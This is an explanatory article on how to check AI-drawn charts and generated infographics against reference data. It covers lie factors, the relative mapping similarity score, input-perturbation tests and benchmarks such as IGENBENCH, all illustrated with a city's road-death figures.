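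Some unsupported numbers appear because a system plans a chart before it knows whether the data exist. Yue and colleagues examined 20 reports from a pipeline that worked this way and ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. Even after a checking step, 80.8 percent of the plotted values had no support in the evidence it had collected. Removing every chart that contained an untraceable value cut the average from 6 charts per report to 1.45. This is a good reason to list missing data. If the official asks for a monthly chart, the list should already record that the city has only annual totals.

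The audit accepted values within 10 percent of the source, which is too loose for the city's chart. The true values are 50 for 2021 and 44 for 2025. Bars of 46 and 48 would each pass, but the chart would show a rise instead of a fall. The list therefore needs entries for the relations between values, even when each value has its own check.

Lin and Tang's results also point to faulty data. They checked 200 AI-written reports by hand and found false numbers in 38.5 percent of them. Many of these numbers looked plausible but came from the wrong column or were ten times too large or too small. In 22 percent of the reports, a chart disagreed with its table, for example by showing growth of 20 percent where the table gave 5 percent. They do not break these rates down by model, but their benchmark included newer models than DEEPCHART did. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 78.8 out of 100 for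 agreement between charts and data, while DeepSeek-R1, an older model that drew its charts by running code, scored 85.1.

A system can also find the right page and misread it. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested nine models on questions about charts and tables in long documents. Even when given exactly the pages that contained the answer, the best model answered only 81.7 percent of the questions correctly. The models had the most trouble with tables in financial reports.

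### Accurate charts, false conclusions

A chart with correct numbers can still mislead by leaving others out. Suppose the official's chart starts in 2023, with bars for 47, 46 and 44. All three numbers are correct, but the decline now seems to begin with the new speed limit. The chart fails the test only because the list requires it to show the earlier fall.

Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, found that this sort of thing was common in real arguments. They collected 9,958 Twitter posts from 2020 and 2021 that contained charts about COVID-19. Of these, 1,539 used a chart to argue for a position, for example against lockdowns or in favor of vaccines. About 84 percent of those posts contained an error of reasoning, while only 12 percent had a chart that broke a common design rule, for example with a truncated axis. Neutral posts broke design rules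 just as often. The most frequent reasoning errors were inferring a cause from the chart, in 45 percent of the opinionated posts, and cherry-picking, in 37 percent. (One researcher did all the final labeling, so these percentages depend on that person's judgment.)

One post compared US cases in the summer of 2020, before vaccines, with the same weeks of 2021. Cases were higher in August 2021, and the person posting concluded that vaccination had failed. The chart left out the months in between, when cases had dropped steeply as vaccination got under way.

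Another widely shared chart, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, showed that most people infected in a Massachusetts outbreak had been vaccinated. Some took this as evidence that vaccinated people were "super-spreaders". The chart left out how many people in the area were vaccinated. In a hypothetical town where 9 of 90 vaccinated people and 3 of 10 unvaccinated people catch the disease, three quarters of the cases are among the vaccinated, but an unvaccinated person is three times as likely to catch it.

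Lisnic and colleagues explain such arguments through hidden premises, the unstated assumptions that a conclusion depends on. The conclusion about super-spreaders, for instance, assumes that the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups are about the same size. To write the "must appear" column, the tester can consider the conclusions people may want to draw from the visual, work out what each one assumes, and add any fact that shows the assumption to be false or doubtful. Anyone who credits the speed limit with the whole fall in deaths assumes that deaths would otherwise have stayed level. The decline before 2023 makes that doubtful, so the tester adds it to the column.

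In the opinionated posts, 58 percent of the charts were screenshots from reputable sources such as governments and news outlets. A chart that is faithful on a health agency's website could mislead when someone reposts it with their own caption. The list of facts should therefore apply to the visual as people will see it, including its title, caption and surrounding text.

These habits also appear in charts about subjects other than the pandemic. *Data Visualization Influencers* (2026) documents cherry-picked data and time frames in political charts on X (formerly Twitter). For example, charts comparing immigration under Presidents Trump and Biden mostly ignored how COVID-19 quarantine policies affected the number of migrants who could enter the country.

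Software that looks for misleading charts may not help. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) introduced Misviz, a benchmark for such software that covers 12 kinds of misleading chart. Its developers deliberately excluded charts that break no design rule and deceive only alongside a particular claim. A detector could therefore get a perfect score on Misviz and still be unable to recognize that a chart's start year was chosen to support a claim.

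### The objection that no visual is neutral

If omissions can mislead, and every visual omits something, it may seem that no visual can be faithful. The best support for this objection comes from *Visualization Rhetoric* (Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2011), which examined 51 professionally made visualizations, many from news organizations such as the New York Times and the BBC, for techniques that favor one interpretation over others. It found them in the choice of data, the way the visual represents it, the accompanying text and the interactive controls. Some were practically unavoidable, because a designer has to leave out some variables and an interactive graphic has to open on some view.

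One of their examples is a New York Times interactive map of US census results. The map drew on official data, cited its sources and let readers look up any address. But it opened on race and ethnicity, so most readers would see the country in those terms first. Under "Housing and Families", it showed only one kind of family, same-sex couples.

Even the type of chart can suggest a trend that the data don't contain. Hullman and Diakopoulos distinguish what a chart directly represents, such as a value shown by the height of a bar (denotation), from what it also suggests, such as the trend over time implied by a line (connotation). They cite an experiment in which a line graph of height and sex led people to describe the data with statements such as "as a person gets taller they become more male".

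Lisnic and colleagues had a related difficulty when four annotators rated 400 posts from "not at all deceptive" to "extremely deceptive". The annotators' agreement was 0.243, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual advice is to discard ratings when agreement is below 0.667. The annotators had focused on different features, given design rules different weight, and been influenced by their own beliefs about the pandemic.

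These findings are a good reason to ask whether a visual agrees with a stated list of facts, given a stated purpose, rather than whether it is neutral or deceptive overall. One designer might draw the city's totals as blue bars and another as a gray line, with different titles, and both charts can pass despite these rhetorical choices. A chart that shows 54 deaths in 2025 fails however it is designed, because that number doesn't match the list.

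People also seem able to agree on such lists. When three annotators redid 50 of Lin and Tang's tasks, their agreement with the original results was 0.85. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 0.243, because the two teams used different statistics and Lin and Tang's annotators all followed the same AI-assisted procedure, which would push them toward the same answers. Still, it suggests that people agree more when the question is narrower.

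Hullman and Diakopoulos set out to describe rhetoric rather than condemn it, but they warn that it can make readers' interpretations less accurate, which presupposes that some interpretations are more accurate than others. Diakopoulos's later *Ethics in Data-Driven Visual Storytelling* examines the ethical questions that arise in acquiring, transforming and presenting data.

The reply works only as well as the list, though. An official who wants credit for the speed limit could leave out the earlier decline, and the chart that starts in 2023 would then pass. Publishing the list and inviting an opponent of the limit to add entries would make this harder but would not fully prevent it, because the facts may have been selected before anyone started writing the list. The city supplied figures from 2021 onward. If it had counted 41 deaths in 2020, the decline would depend on the starting year,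 and a tester who never asked for earlier figures would not find out.

There is also no obvious point to stop adding context. Traffic may have grown, serious injuries may have risen while deaths fell, and neighboring cities may have seen the same decline without changing their limits. Each of these facts could matter to a resident, but a chart that included them all would be unreadable. The stated purpose helps in deciding which to include, but reasonable people can disagree about the purpose too.

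Emphasis is harder still to list. "Road deaths down 12 percent since 2021" and "44 people killed on our roads in 2025" are both true, and either could be the title of the same accurate bar chart. The first sounds like good news, but the second sounds like a call for action. A tester can rule out false titles, but the city's table doesn't determine which of these two the chart should have.

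## Checking a chart against its data

To check a code-drawn chart, the tester reruns the program, compares the plotted values with the reference facts, inspects the axes and other encodings, and finally reads the values back from the picture without looking at the code. This last check is the slowest, but some faults are visible only in the picture.

### Running the program and comparing the values

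The tester should run the program on a fresh copy of the city's table and see whether it produces the picture that the official received. If it doesn't, someone may have edited the picture afterwards, or the program may have used a different file. The program may also crash. According to *PlotGen-Bench* (2026), plotting code written by GPT-5 crashed mostly because it used numbers of the wrong type or size or called functions that do not exist.

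The tester needs to take the values from the finished chart rather than from the list near the top of the program (50, 49, 47, 46, 44), because a program can sort, group or add up its data before drawing anything. *VisEval* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automated this step for a benchmark of model-written charts by saving each chart as an SVG file and extracting the plotted values. A tester can do the same by hand. If the axis runs from 0 to 50 over 500 pixels, each death takes up 10 pixels, so the bar for 2025, with 44 deaths, should be 440 pixels tall. A bar of 470 pixels means that the program plotted 47.

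Some of the faults that Chen and colleagues found would be hard to spot by skimming the code. In one chart, GPT-4 counted some faculty members twice because the table contained duplicate rows. In another program, the code counted records, although the comment above it described a count of students and faculty. Something similar could happen if the official supplied a file with one row per fatal crash. A program that counted the rows would plot crashes but label them as deaths, so a crash that killed three people would add only one to the total.

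### The lie factor

A chart can plot the right values on an axis that distorts them, so the tester notes where each axis starts and ends, which way it runs, and whether its ticks are evenly spaced. For bars, the lie factor measures the distortion. It is the size of the change as drawn, divided by the size of the change in the data. Edward Tufte introduced it in a 1983 book on statistical graphics, and Lo, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Why Change My Design*, describe it as a rare quantitative way of identifying misleading charts.

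In the infographic whose axis starts at 40, the bar for 2021 is 10 units tall and the bar for 2025 is 4 units tall:

- change as drawn: (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 60 percent
- change in the data: (50 − 44) ÷ 50 = 12 percent
- lie factor: 60 ÷ 12 = 5

The lie factor equals the first value divided by its distance from the start of the axis, here 50 ÷ (50 − 40) = 5. The final value doesn't affect it. The lie factor would be 2 if the axis started at 25, and 1 if it started at zero.

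Broadcast charts can be much more distorted. Correll and colleagues reproduce a Fox News chart of tax rates in which the second bar is six times as tall as the first, though the second rate is only 1.13 times the first. Bar height increases by 500 percent and the rate by 13 percent, so the lie factor is about 38.

The lie factor depends on which bar comes first. From 2025 back to 2021, the data rise by 13.6 percent and the bars by 150 percent, so the same chart has a lie factor of 11. Here the dates give the order, but a chart comparing two cities has no natural first bar, so the tester should always report which values went into the calculation.

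The measure also assumes that viewers read a value from a length. That is true of bars, but a line chart shows values by position and slope. The measure could be applied to each point's height above the axis, giving 5 for a line chart that starts at 40, but readers don't need that height. Correll and colleagues quote the writer Alberto Cairo, who usually advises a zero baseline only when height or length shows the value, and Tufte himself, who later advised against stretching a time series down to zero if that hides the data. In their own experiments, however, cutting the axis exaggerated changes about as much in line charts as in bar charts, so exempting line charts would be a mistake. For the city's chart, a better test is whether the axis leaves room for the chance variation of about 7 deaths a year, which an axis from 40 to 50 does not.

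A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, has no zero. If bars start at 1 on such a scale, the fall from 50 to 44 shortens the last bar by about 3 percent, for a lie factor of 0.27. If they start at 10, it shortens by about 8 percent, for a lie factor of 0.66, though both charts plot every value correctly.

The zero points of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are arbitrary, so the "size of the change in the data" depends on the unit. Warming from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is a rise of 10 percent, while the same warming in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 51.8, is a rise of 3.6 percent. A zero baseline can also hide the change that matters. Correll and colleagues give the examples of stock charts, where a small movement can be worth a lot of money, and process charts, which are meant to show departures from an expected value. Either kind of chart could have a perfect lie factor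 of 1 and still be useless because the change is too small to see.

### Reading the values back from the picture

The software that draws a chart can hide values that the program contains. *ChartJudgeBench* describes model-written charts whose axis limits cut off the largest points. If the city's vertical axis stopped at 48, the bars for 2021 and 2022 would both be cut off at the top edge and look equally tall, even though the program contains the correct values of 50 and 49.

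To read a bar by hand, the tester measures the positions of two ticks and the top of the bar. Suppose the tick for 0 is 600 pixels from the top of the image, the tick for 50 is at 100 pixels, and the top of the bar is at 160. Each death takes up 10 pixels, so the bar shows (600 − 160) ÷ 10 = 44 deaths. Ideally, the person measuring has not seen the reference facts, since someone who expects 44 is likely to read the bar as 44.

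For hundreds of charts, testers usually have a model turn each picture into a table and then score that table against the true one. A widely used score is relative mapping similarity, which Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *DePlot*, defined for software that converts plots to tables. It works as follows:

1. Split each table into entries with a row label, a column label and a value, such as "2025, deaths, 44". The order of the entries does not matter.
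2. Pair up the entries whose labels are most alike. The distance between two labels is roughly the share of characters that one would have to edit to turn one into the other. Any distance above 0.5 counts as 1.
3. For each pair, compute the numeric error D = min(1, |p − t| ÷ |t|), where p is the value read from the picture and t is the true value. Any error above 0.1 counts as 1.
4. Give the pair a score of (1 − label distance) × (1 − D).
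5. Add up the scores. Divide the total by the number of entries read to get the precision P, and by the number of true entries to get the recall R. The final score is 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The scorer also tries the table with its rows and columns exchanged, and keeps the better result.

Suppose a model reads four of the city's bars correctly but misreads the 44 for 2025 as 47. The numeric error is 3 ÷ 44 = 0.068, so that pair scores 0.932 and the other four score 1 each. The total is 4.932, and with five entries in both tables the final score is 0.986. That looks nearly perfect, but in this reading deaths went up in the last year. If the model had read 49, the error of 0.114 would have exceeded the limit of 0.1, the pair would have scored 0, and the final score would have been 0.8. If it had skipped 2025, the final score would have been 0.89. The score is useful for comparing readers over many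 charts, but unsuitable for passing or failing a single chart.

Relative mapping similarity improves on a simpler score that compares the numbers but ignores their labels. Six researchers rated 50 extracted tables for Liu and colleagues, and their ratings correlated at 0.87 with relative mapping similarity and 0.46 with the simpler score. If a model read the city's totals in reverse order, the simpler score would still be perfect, while relative mapping similarity would be 0.57. The scores' names are easy to confuse. *PlotPick* (2026) warns that its first version used the name of the stricter score for one that compares only numbers, and that the results are not comparable.

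Relative mapping similarity ignores the order of the entries, so a chart with its years scrambled along the axis would score 1 as long as every bar kept its label. Chen and colleagues check order separately from values, and other testers should too.

Dividing by the true value also makes some errors count for more than they should. Song, Efat and Tavanapong (2026), in *Assessing Y-Axis Influence*, give an example of a model misreading two points on the same chart by 200 units each. The relative error is 0.33 for the lower point and 0.02 for the higher one, though both readings look equally far off. They propose dividing by a fifth of the distance between labeled ticks instead. If the city's axis has a tick every 10 deaths, the divisor is 2 deaths. Reading 44 as 47 then gives an error of 1.5, which counts as a complete miss and lowers the chart's score to 0.8. This seems closer to how a careful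 viewer would judge the mistake, but the score then depends on the designer's choice of ticks. With a tick every 50 deaths, the same misreading would leave the score at 0.94.

Models are still uneven in how accurately they extract data from charts. For *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) made 1,000 charts from World Bank data with no values printed on them. In May 2026 they reported relative mapping similarity scores (out of 100) of 87.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 61.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.3 for GPT-5.1. On an older benchmark, where charts are simpler and often have their values printed on them, the same models scored between 84.8 and 88.2. Newer models have since replaced all three.

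That difference matters for the infographic, which has correct numbers above its bars. A model asked for the value of the last bar may copy the printed 44 instead of reading the bar's height. To test the bars themselves, the tester should first remove the printed numbers from a copy of the chart.

Accuracy also depends on the type of chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.2 on grouped bars and 79.2 on area charts, while GPT-5.1 scored 67.9 and 29.5. A poor reading may therefore come from the model rather than the chart, so the tester should measure a disputed value by hand before failing a chart over it. Berkane and colleagues also had models read each chart up to 20 times and took the median for every cell, which raised the score of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, from 52.9 to 56.2. Scores tended to be worse on charts where the repeated readings disagreed, but a model that makes the same mistake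 every time will show no disagreement.

### Changing the input

A chart can match today's data by luck or because someone typed the answers in. Changing the data and drawing the chart again can expose this. Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, derive their principles from one equation, which also shows how such a test works:

v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁

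Here α is a change to the data, r₁ and r₂ are ways of storing data in a computer, v is the method of drawing, and ω is a change to the picture. Read from right to left, the left side means changing the data, storing the result and drawing it, while the right side means storing and drawing the original data and then changing the picture. Both must produce the same picture. For example, if α replaces 44 with 47, ω must lengthen the last bar by 3 deaths and leave the other bars unchanged.

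Kindlmann and Scheidegger name four ways a chart can fail. In a hallucinator, the picture changes because the computer stores the same data differently. In a confuser, the data change but the picture stays the same. The infographic has a confuser because its axis starts at 40, so if deaths fell to 38 or 35, neither value would produce a visible bar. In a jumbler, an important change in the data makes no clear difference to the picture, and in a misleader, a trivial change in the data makes an obvious difference.

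McNutt and colleagues turned this account into tests that software can run. They borrowed a technique programmers use to test software when they don't know the right answer. The table combines some of their tests with others for the city's chart.

| Change | What should happen | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| List 2025 first in the file | Nothing moves | The program draws the years in file order |
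| Change 44 to 47 | The last bar grows to 47, and "down 12 percent" becomes "down 6 percent" | The program contains typed-in values or a fixed caption |
| Change 44 to 38 | The last bar gets shorter but stays visible | The axis starts too high |
| Delete the total for 2023 | A gap or a note appears | The program draws missing data as zero or makes up a value |
| Make the bars half transparent | The same bars appear, only paler | Some bars hide behind others |
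| Resample the records behind each bar at random, with repeats | The bars mostly keep their order | A few unusual records decide the result |
| Cut every group of records to the size of the smallest | The bars mostly keep their order | One bar rests on too few records |

The two tests on records only work when each bar summarizes many records, such as the average speed on each street, so they can't be used on the city's table, which has one number per bar. McNutt and colleagues tried these tests on 600 simulated datasets, each with two groups whose averages appeared as bars. The bars became less stable as the researchers shrank a group or added more outliers to it. They did not settle how much instability should fail a chart, since that depends on the task.

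After changing a number, the tester should compare values rather than pixels, because plotting software often picks a new range for the axis. Changing one total from 44 to 30 might then resize every bar, even though the other four totals are the same. The new range isn't necessarily a fault, but it could mislead residents who compare this year's chart with last year's.

Some confusers are harmless too, and *Algebraic Visualization Design for Pedagogy* notes that designers may accept them as a trade-off. For example, a bar showing total deaths in 2025 looks the same whether the deaths came in January or in July, which is acceptable if the chart is meant to show yearly totals.

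A program could put every bar in the wrong place and still pass the test of changing 44 to 47. If it always added 3 to each total, for example, the last bar would grow by the right amount. The tests therefore work only alongside a direct comparison of the values.

### What fixed rules can find

Linters are tools that flag code that is valid but likely to cause problems, and several researchers have built linters for charts. According to Lo and colleagues, McNutt and Kindlmann wrote one for Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. VizLinter checks charts written in Vega-Lite, a language for describing charts in short, structured text, and Visualint highlights the faulty part on the chart itself.

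The linter in *Is this chart lying to me?* takes a list of every tick on the chart, with its label and position, and checks for six faults: an axis that does not start at zero, an upside-down axis, two vertical axes with different scales, evenly spaced ticks with unevenly spaced values, bins of unequal size, and items in an odd order. It would flag the infographic's axis, but it has no rule about arrows, so it would miss the suggestion that the speed limit caused the fall.

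It would also miss bars that do not match their printed numbers, because it does not check the bars themselves. This was the most common fault in Misviz, the benchmark's collection of real charts, affecting 32 percent of them. Many of those charts came from websites that collect bad examples, so the figure is weak evidence about charts in general. For a code-drawn chart, comparing bar heights with the reference values catches this fault.

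The linter did better than models that judged the image when the charts were synthetic, but worse when they were real. It first had to recover the ticks from the image, using software that its developers had trained on synthetic charts and that often failed on real ones. A tester who has the code that drew a chart can get the ticks directly from the plotting library, so rules should be more dependable for code-drawn charts than the results on real images suggest.

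Language models can also look for faults in a chart's description without seeing the picture. *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?* (2026) tested this on 2,000 Vega-Lite descriptions. Larger models generally did better, though results varied by the kind of fault, and some models did not answer in the required format.

A linter's warning is only a reason to look more closely. McNutt and colleagues point out that linter designers usually prefer a false alarm to a missed fault, and let users switch off a rule when they judge that it doesn't apply. Someone drawing a line chart of body temperature would be right to ignore a warning that the axis doesn't start at zero.

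### Where model-written charts go wrong

VisEval (Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 2,524 requests for charts based on 146 databases. The best, GPT-4, produced a chart of the right type with the right data and order 75 percent of the time when it used Matplotlib. About 3 percent of its programs did not produce a chart, and 21 percent drew one that did not match the request. With Seaborn, a library meant to make Matplotlib easier to use, 25 percent of its programs failed to produce a chart, and only 59 percent of requests resulted in a correct one. Testers should report which plotting library they used, since it can change a model's score considerably.

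Newer models still make many mistakes on harder requests. In *Where LLMs Fail with Visualization DSLs* (October 2026), Han, McNutt and Isaacs gave 41 tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Each model had to write every chart in ten languages that represent charts as structured descriptions, including Vega-Lite. The researchers added decoy columns to the data and specific demands to the requests, such as a color for each category. Claude Opus 4.7 judged each picture against eleven pass-or-fail requirements, and one of the researchers audited its judgments.

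Of the 1,230 attempts, 78 percent produced a picture. All 123 attempts in ChartML, a recent language that none of the models knew, failed. Without them, the figure is 87 percent. Only 43 percent of the pictures, 416 out of 964, met all eleven requirements. The share of pictures that did so was 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 38 percent for GPT-5.

The requirements also covered style and readability, so it would be wrong to conclude that more than half of the charts misstated their data. The researchers had made the tasks hard on purpose after finding that the models handled simple requests very well, so the models could probably draw five bars for the city correctly. The models also had no documentation for the languages and only one try at each chart.

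Han and colleagues sorted the failures into four patterns. In one, the model chose the right column of data but put it in the wrong place. For example, Gemini had to draw donations as wedges, with a different color for each donation channel, such as web or mobile. It put the channel names where the language requires the names of whole datasets, so the wedges did not get the requested colors.

Another kind of error came from settings that the model left out. GPT-5 drew a line chart of ferry passengers by day of the week, with the right columns on the right axes. It did not specify the order of the days, so Vega-Lite sorted them alphabetically by default, and the line ran from Friday to Monday to Saturday. The chart would get full marks on relative mapping similarity because every value still has its proper label, but readers would see a weekly pattern that did not exist.

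Models also tried workarounds when a charting language did not offer the requested type of chart. GPT-5 tried to build a radar chart, which plots several scores around a circle, by combining Vega-Lite components in a way the language does not support. The resulting chart had a title and a legend but almost no data. Gemini successfully made one bar chart look like several by leaving gaps between groups of bars.

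The remaining pattern was poor layout, such as a legend that ran into the title. A reader who can't make out the legend can't tell which line is which, even if the chart misstates nothing. Software can find such overlaps by measuring the position of every element. For VisEval, Chen and colleagues first asked a vision model whether any text overlapped or ran off the edge, but found it too unreliable. They then took the measurements in a simulated browser, which gave the right answer for all 100 charts in their check.

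These models received small, clean tables, so they could not make the extraction errors that Tang and colleagues found in charts based on long documents. Stronger models seem typically to make errors in placing the data. *RealChart2Code* (2026), which analyzed failures in turning charts into code, reports that open-weight models often wrote programs that did not run, while proprietary models mostly got the structure right but attached data to the wrong axis or series.

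The same analysis found that when a user asked for a specific change to a chart, models often made the change but broke something that had been right before. If the official asks for the infographic's axis to start at zero, the new version may fix the axis but lose the bar for 2022. The tester therefore has to repeat every check after each correction.

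## Checking infographics drawn by image generators

When an image generator draws an infographic, the tester has no program to rerun and no plotted values to extract. Changing the input doesn't help much either, because replacing 44 with 47 in the prompt may change the whole infographic, and the tester can't tell which differences the new number caused. The generator also draws every title, digit, icon and label, and it can get any of them wrong.

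*Introducing Nano Banana Pro* lists infographics among the things Google's image generator can make from data. Berkeley Lab's *IT Holiday Infographic* describes how staff at the US laboratory asked Nano Banana Pro for a festive summary of the IT division's year. The image left out the section on content and turned the section on security into an ice castle with a happy elf.

With no program to inspect, testers mostly rely on atomic questions, which a person or an automated judge answers by looking at the picture.

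### From resemblance to questions

Similarity to an infographic that a person made from the same data can be a poor guide to whether a generated one is correct. In IGENBENCH, Tang and colleagues tried four standard measures of image similarity. On one, which compares the general content of two pictures, Nano Banana Pro and a weaker generator called Z-Image-Turbo both scored 0.80. But Nano Banana Pro passed 90 percent of the questions about its infographics, and Z-Image-Turbo passed 35 percent. Two measures that compare pixels barely correlated with the share of questions passed (0.05 and 0.08). This makes sense, since an infographic that prints 54 deaths instead of 44 differs from the correct one by only a few pixels.

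Hu and colleagues proposed the question-based method in *TIFA* (2023). A language model reads the prompt and writes questions with their expected answers, and a second model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match. For a prompt that asks for five bars, one question might be "How many bars are there?" *TIFA* measures only whether a picture follows its prompt, so a picture that follows a false prompt can score well. A later benchmark, *I-HallA* (2024), used questions to test whether pictures of subjects from science and history textbooks were factually correct, including on facts the prompt didn't state.

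Researchers now use yes/no checklists for many kinds of picture. *TRACE-Bench* (2026) applies them to images that combine several reference pictures. Four automated judges gave the same answers as people 85 to 88 percent of the time. That may be good enough for ranking generators, but at that rate a judge that answers nine questions about an infographic will get about one wrong.

### How IGENBENCH works

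Tang and colleagues started from 42,315 published infographics, many of them from Statista and Visual Capitalist, two publishers of data graphics. They selected 600, covering 30 chart types. A model described the layout of each one and extracted its data, and people corrected the results. Each prompt contains the description followed by the full data table, so the generator only has to draw the data, not find it.

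Another model turned each sentence of the description into a yes/no question. Prompts often omit basic requirements, so Tang and colleagues added questions about whether all the data appear, whether they are in order, and whether the sizes of the shapes match the values. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge whose scores were closest to people's, answered each question from the picture.

The questions fall into ten types. The examples below are for the city's chart, and the scores are the percentages of questions that generators passed in the January 2026 results.

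| Type | Example | Nano Banana Pro | Average of ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data completeness | Are there bars for exactly five years, 2021 to 2025? | 84 | 21 |
| Data encoding | Are the heights of the bars in proportion to their values? | 86 | 26 |
| Data ordering | Do the years run from 2021 on the left to 2025 on the right? | 90 | 27 |
| Data marks | Does a vertical bar represent each year? | 87 | 35 |
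| Annotations and callouts | Does the bar for 2024 carry the label 46? | 93 | 40 |
| Axes and scales | Does the vertical axis start at zero? | 93 | 40 |
| Legend and category mapping | Does a key explain the colors of the bars? | 96 | 46 |
| Chart type | Is the main visual a bar chart? | 92 | 49 |
| Title and subtitle | Does the title read "Road deaths, 2021–2025"? | 98 | 54 |
| Decorative elements | Is there a speed-limit sign in the top right corner? | 94 | 66 |

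On average, the generators did worst on completeness, encoding and ordering, and best on decoration. A viewer is likely to notice a missing illustration but not a missing data point. In one test, Nano Banana Pro had to draw a bubble for each of the 15 most visited websites and drew 16, which few people would notice without counting.

The benchmark reports two overall scores for each generator: the share of all questions it passed, and whole-item accuracy, which is the share of its infographics that passed every question. Nano Banana Pro passed 90 percent of the questions, but only 49 percent of its infographics passed every one. Seedream 4.5 passed 61 percent of the questions and got 6 percent of its infographics fully right; GPT-Image-1.5 passed 55 percent and got 12 percent fully right. None of the other seven generators got more than 2 percent fully right.

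Scores varied widely between tasks. The ten generators passed 53 percent of the questions about pie charts but only 25 percent of those about bump charts, which show how rankings change over time. They also did worse when the prompt contained more data. Drawing the city's five bars would be one of the easier tasks, so Nano Banana Pro would probably get them right more than 49 percent of the time.

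Tang and colleagues also checked whether generators had seen the original infographics in training, by repeating the test with 100 infographics that came out after the generators did. Most generators scored about the same, but GPT-Image-1.5 passed only 29 percent of questions, down from 52 percent. Its scores on the main benchmark may therefore be too high.

### Why 90 percent becomes 49 percent

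A score of 90 percent sounds much better than a score of 49 percent, but the second follows largely from the first. If every question were an independent chance to fail, the calculation would be:

- questions per infographic: 5,259 ÷ 600 ≈ 8.8
- chance of passing all of them: 0.90^8.8 ≈ 0.40

The observed figure is 9 points higher. With 600 infographics, such a percentage typically varies by only about 2 points by chance, so the difference suggests that the errors cluster, with several in some infographics and none in more of the others. Infographics failed 0.88 questions on average, but only 51 percent had any errors, so the faulty ones failed about 1.7 questions each, compared with about 1.5 if the errors had been independent.

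A little clustering can produce this gap. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of related yes/no outcomes, a correlation of about 0.08 between the answers for the same infographic is enough to raise 40 percent to 49 percent. This fits another result from Tang and colleagues, who compared how each generator did on different types of question about the same infographic. Most of the correlations were below 0.10, and the highest was 0.21.

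GPT-Image-1.5's errors cluster far more. It passed 55 percent of questions, so if its errors were independent, about 0.5 percent of its infographics would be fully correct, but 12 percent were. Its results also depended more on prompt length than any other generator's, so it may have handled short requests well and failed badly on long ones. The clustering explains how it could pass fewer questions than Seedream 4.5 but produce twice as many correct infographics. Of the two, GPT-Image-1.5 is the better choice for someone who needs infographics to be usable without corrections, even though Seedream ranks higher by questions passed.

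Whole-item accuracy also depends on how many questions the tester asks. With 20 independent questions per infographic instead of 8.8, a generator that passes 90 percent of the questions would get 12 percent of its infographics fully right. Whole-item scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the number and difficulty of the questions are similar. To get 95 percent of its infographics fully right with 8.8 independent questions each, a generator would have to pass 99.4 percent of the questions.

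### Errors that can pass every question

An infographic that passes every question in IGENBENCH can still contain a wrong number. The layout descriptions leave out individual values, and the instructions for the added questions forbid asking one question per row of data or referring to the source data. The judge sees only the picture and the question, so if the city's infographic gave 49 deaths for 2024 instead of 46, the judge could catch the error only if a question included the correct number. Some questions do include values, but the 49 percent may still be too high.

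The judge was also least accurate on encoding, one of the most important question types. Tang and colleagues found that its answers differed from people's on 12 percent of these questions, mostly because it missed errors, but on only 2.5 percent of questions about titles. A tester can use a judge to check whether the label 46 is present but should measure the bar's height directly.

A more basic problem is that most of the questions come from the prompt. Suppose the official asks for an arrow from a speed-limit sign down along the shrinking bars. The benchmark's method would produce the question "Does an arrow run from the speed-limit sign along the bars?", and the misleading infographic would pass because it has the arrow. The tester should therefore write the questions from the reference facts, with one question for each value and others for the unknowns and unsupported claims. A question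 about an unsupported claim could be "Is the picture free of any sign that the new limit caused the fall?"

### The audit that found fault with 99 of 100

In June 2026, *When AI Lies with Charts* reported much worse results for the same generator, Nano Banana Pro. A human expert and an AI model examined 100 of the generator's infographics on 20 themes and found at least one misleading element in 99 of them. Recurring faults included made-up data, inconsistent encodings, unsuitable chart types, missing parts and misleading framing.

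The audit used a list of faults that Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformed by Visualization*, had compiled from charts on the web. They searched for phrases such as "misleading chart" and collected posts from a Reddit forum devoted to bad charts, which gave them 129,125 images. They examined these in random order until they stopped finding new kinds of fault, after 6,500 images. Of those, 1,979 were suitable charts and 1,143 had at least one fault. They sorted the 74 kinds of fault they found into 12 categories, according to the stage at which a chart goes wrong.

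| Stage | Categories | Example in the city's infographic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Garbage-in; lie with statistics | The generator invents a total for 2020 |
| Design | Choice of axis; choice of chart; color mess | The vertical axis starts at 40 |
| Plotting | Incomplete chart; inconsistency; chaotic canvas | The bar labeled 46 is taller than the bar labeled 47 |
| Perception | Visual illusion | The bars are in 3D, so the nearest one looks largest |
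| Interpretation | False linkage; power of words; hidden information | The title reads "Speed limit cuts deaths" |

Visual design errors were about as common in the AI-made infographics as in Lo and colleagues' collection, but bad input data and inconsistency were more prominent in the AI-made ones.

The difference from IGENBENCH is probably due mainly to the source of the data. IGENBENCH puts the full table in the prompt, which leaves little for a generator to make up. The audit's prompts may have named only a topic and left the generator to supply the numbers, which would explain the made-up data. An official who types "make an infographic about road deaths in our city" without attaching the table also leaves the numbers to the generator.

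Some features that IGENBENCH accepts are also faults on the list. When an IGENBENCH prompt asks for a bubble chart, the generator passes by drawing bubbles with areas proportional to the values. Lo and colleagues count the use of area as a fault in itself, because people consistently underestimate differences in area. They cite a rule of thumb that a bubble with twice the area looks only about 1.6 times as large. A bubble chart could therefore pass every question in IGENBENCH and still count as misleading in the audit.

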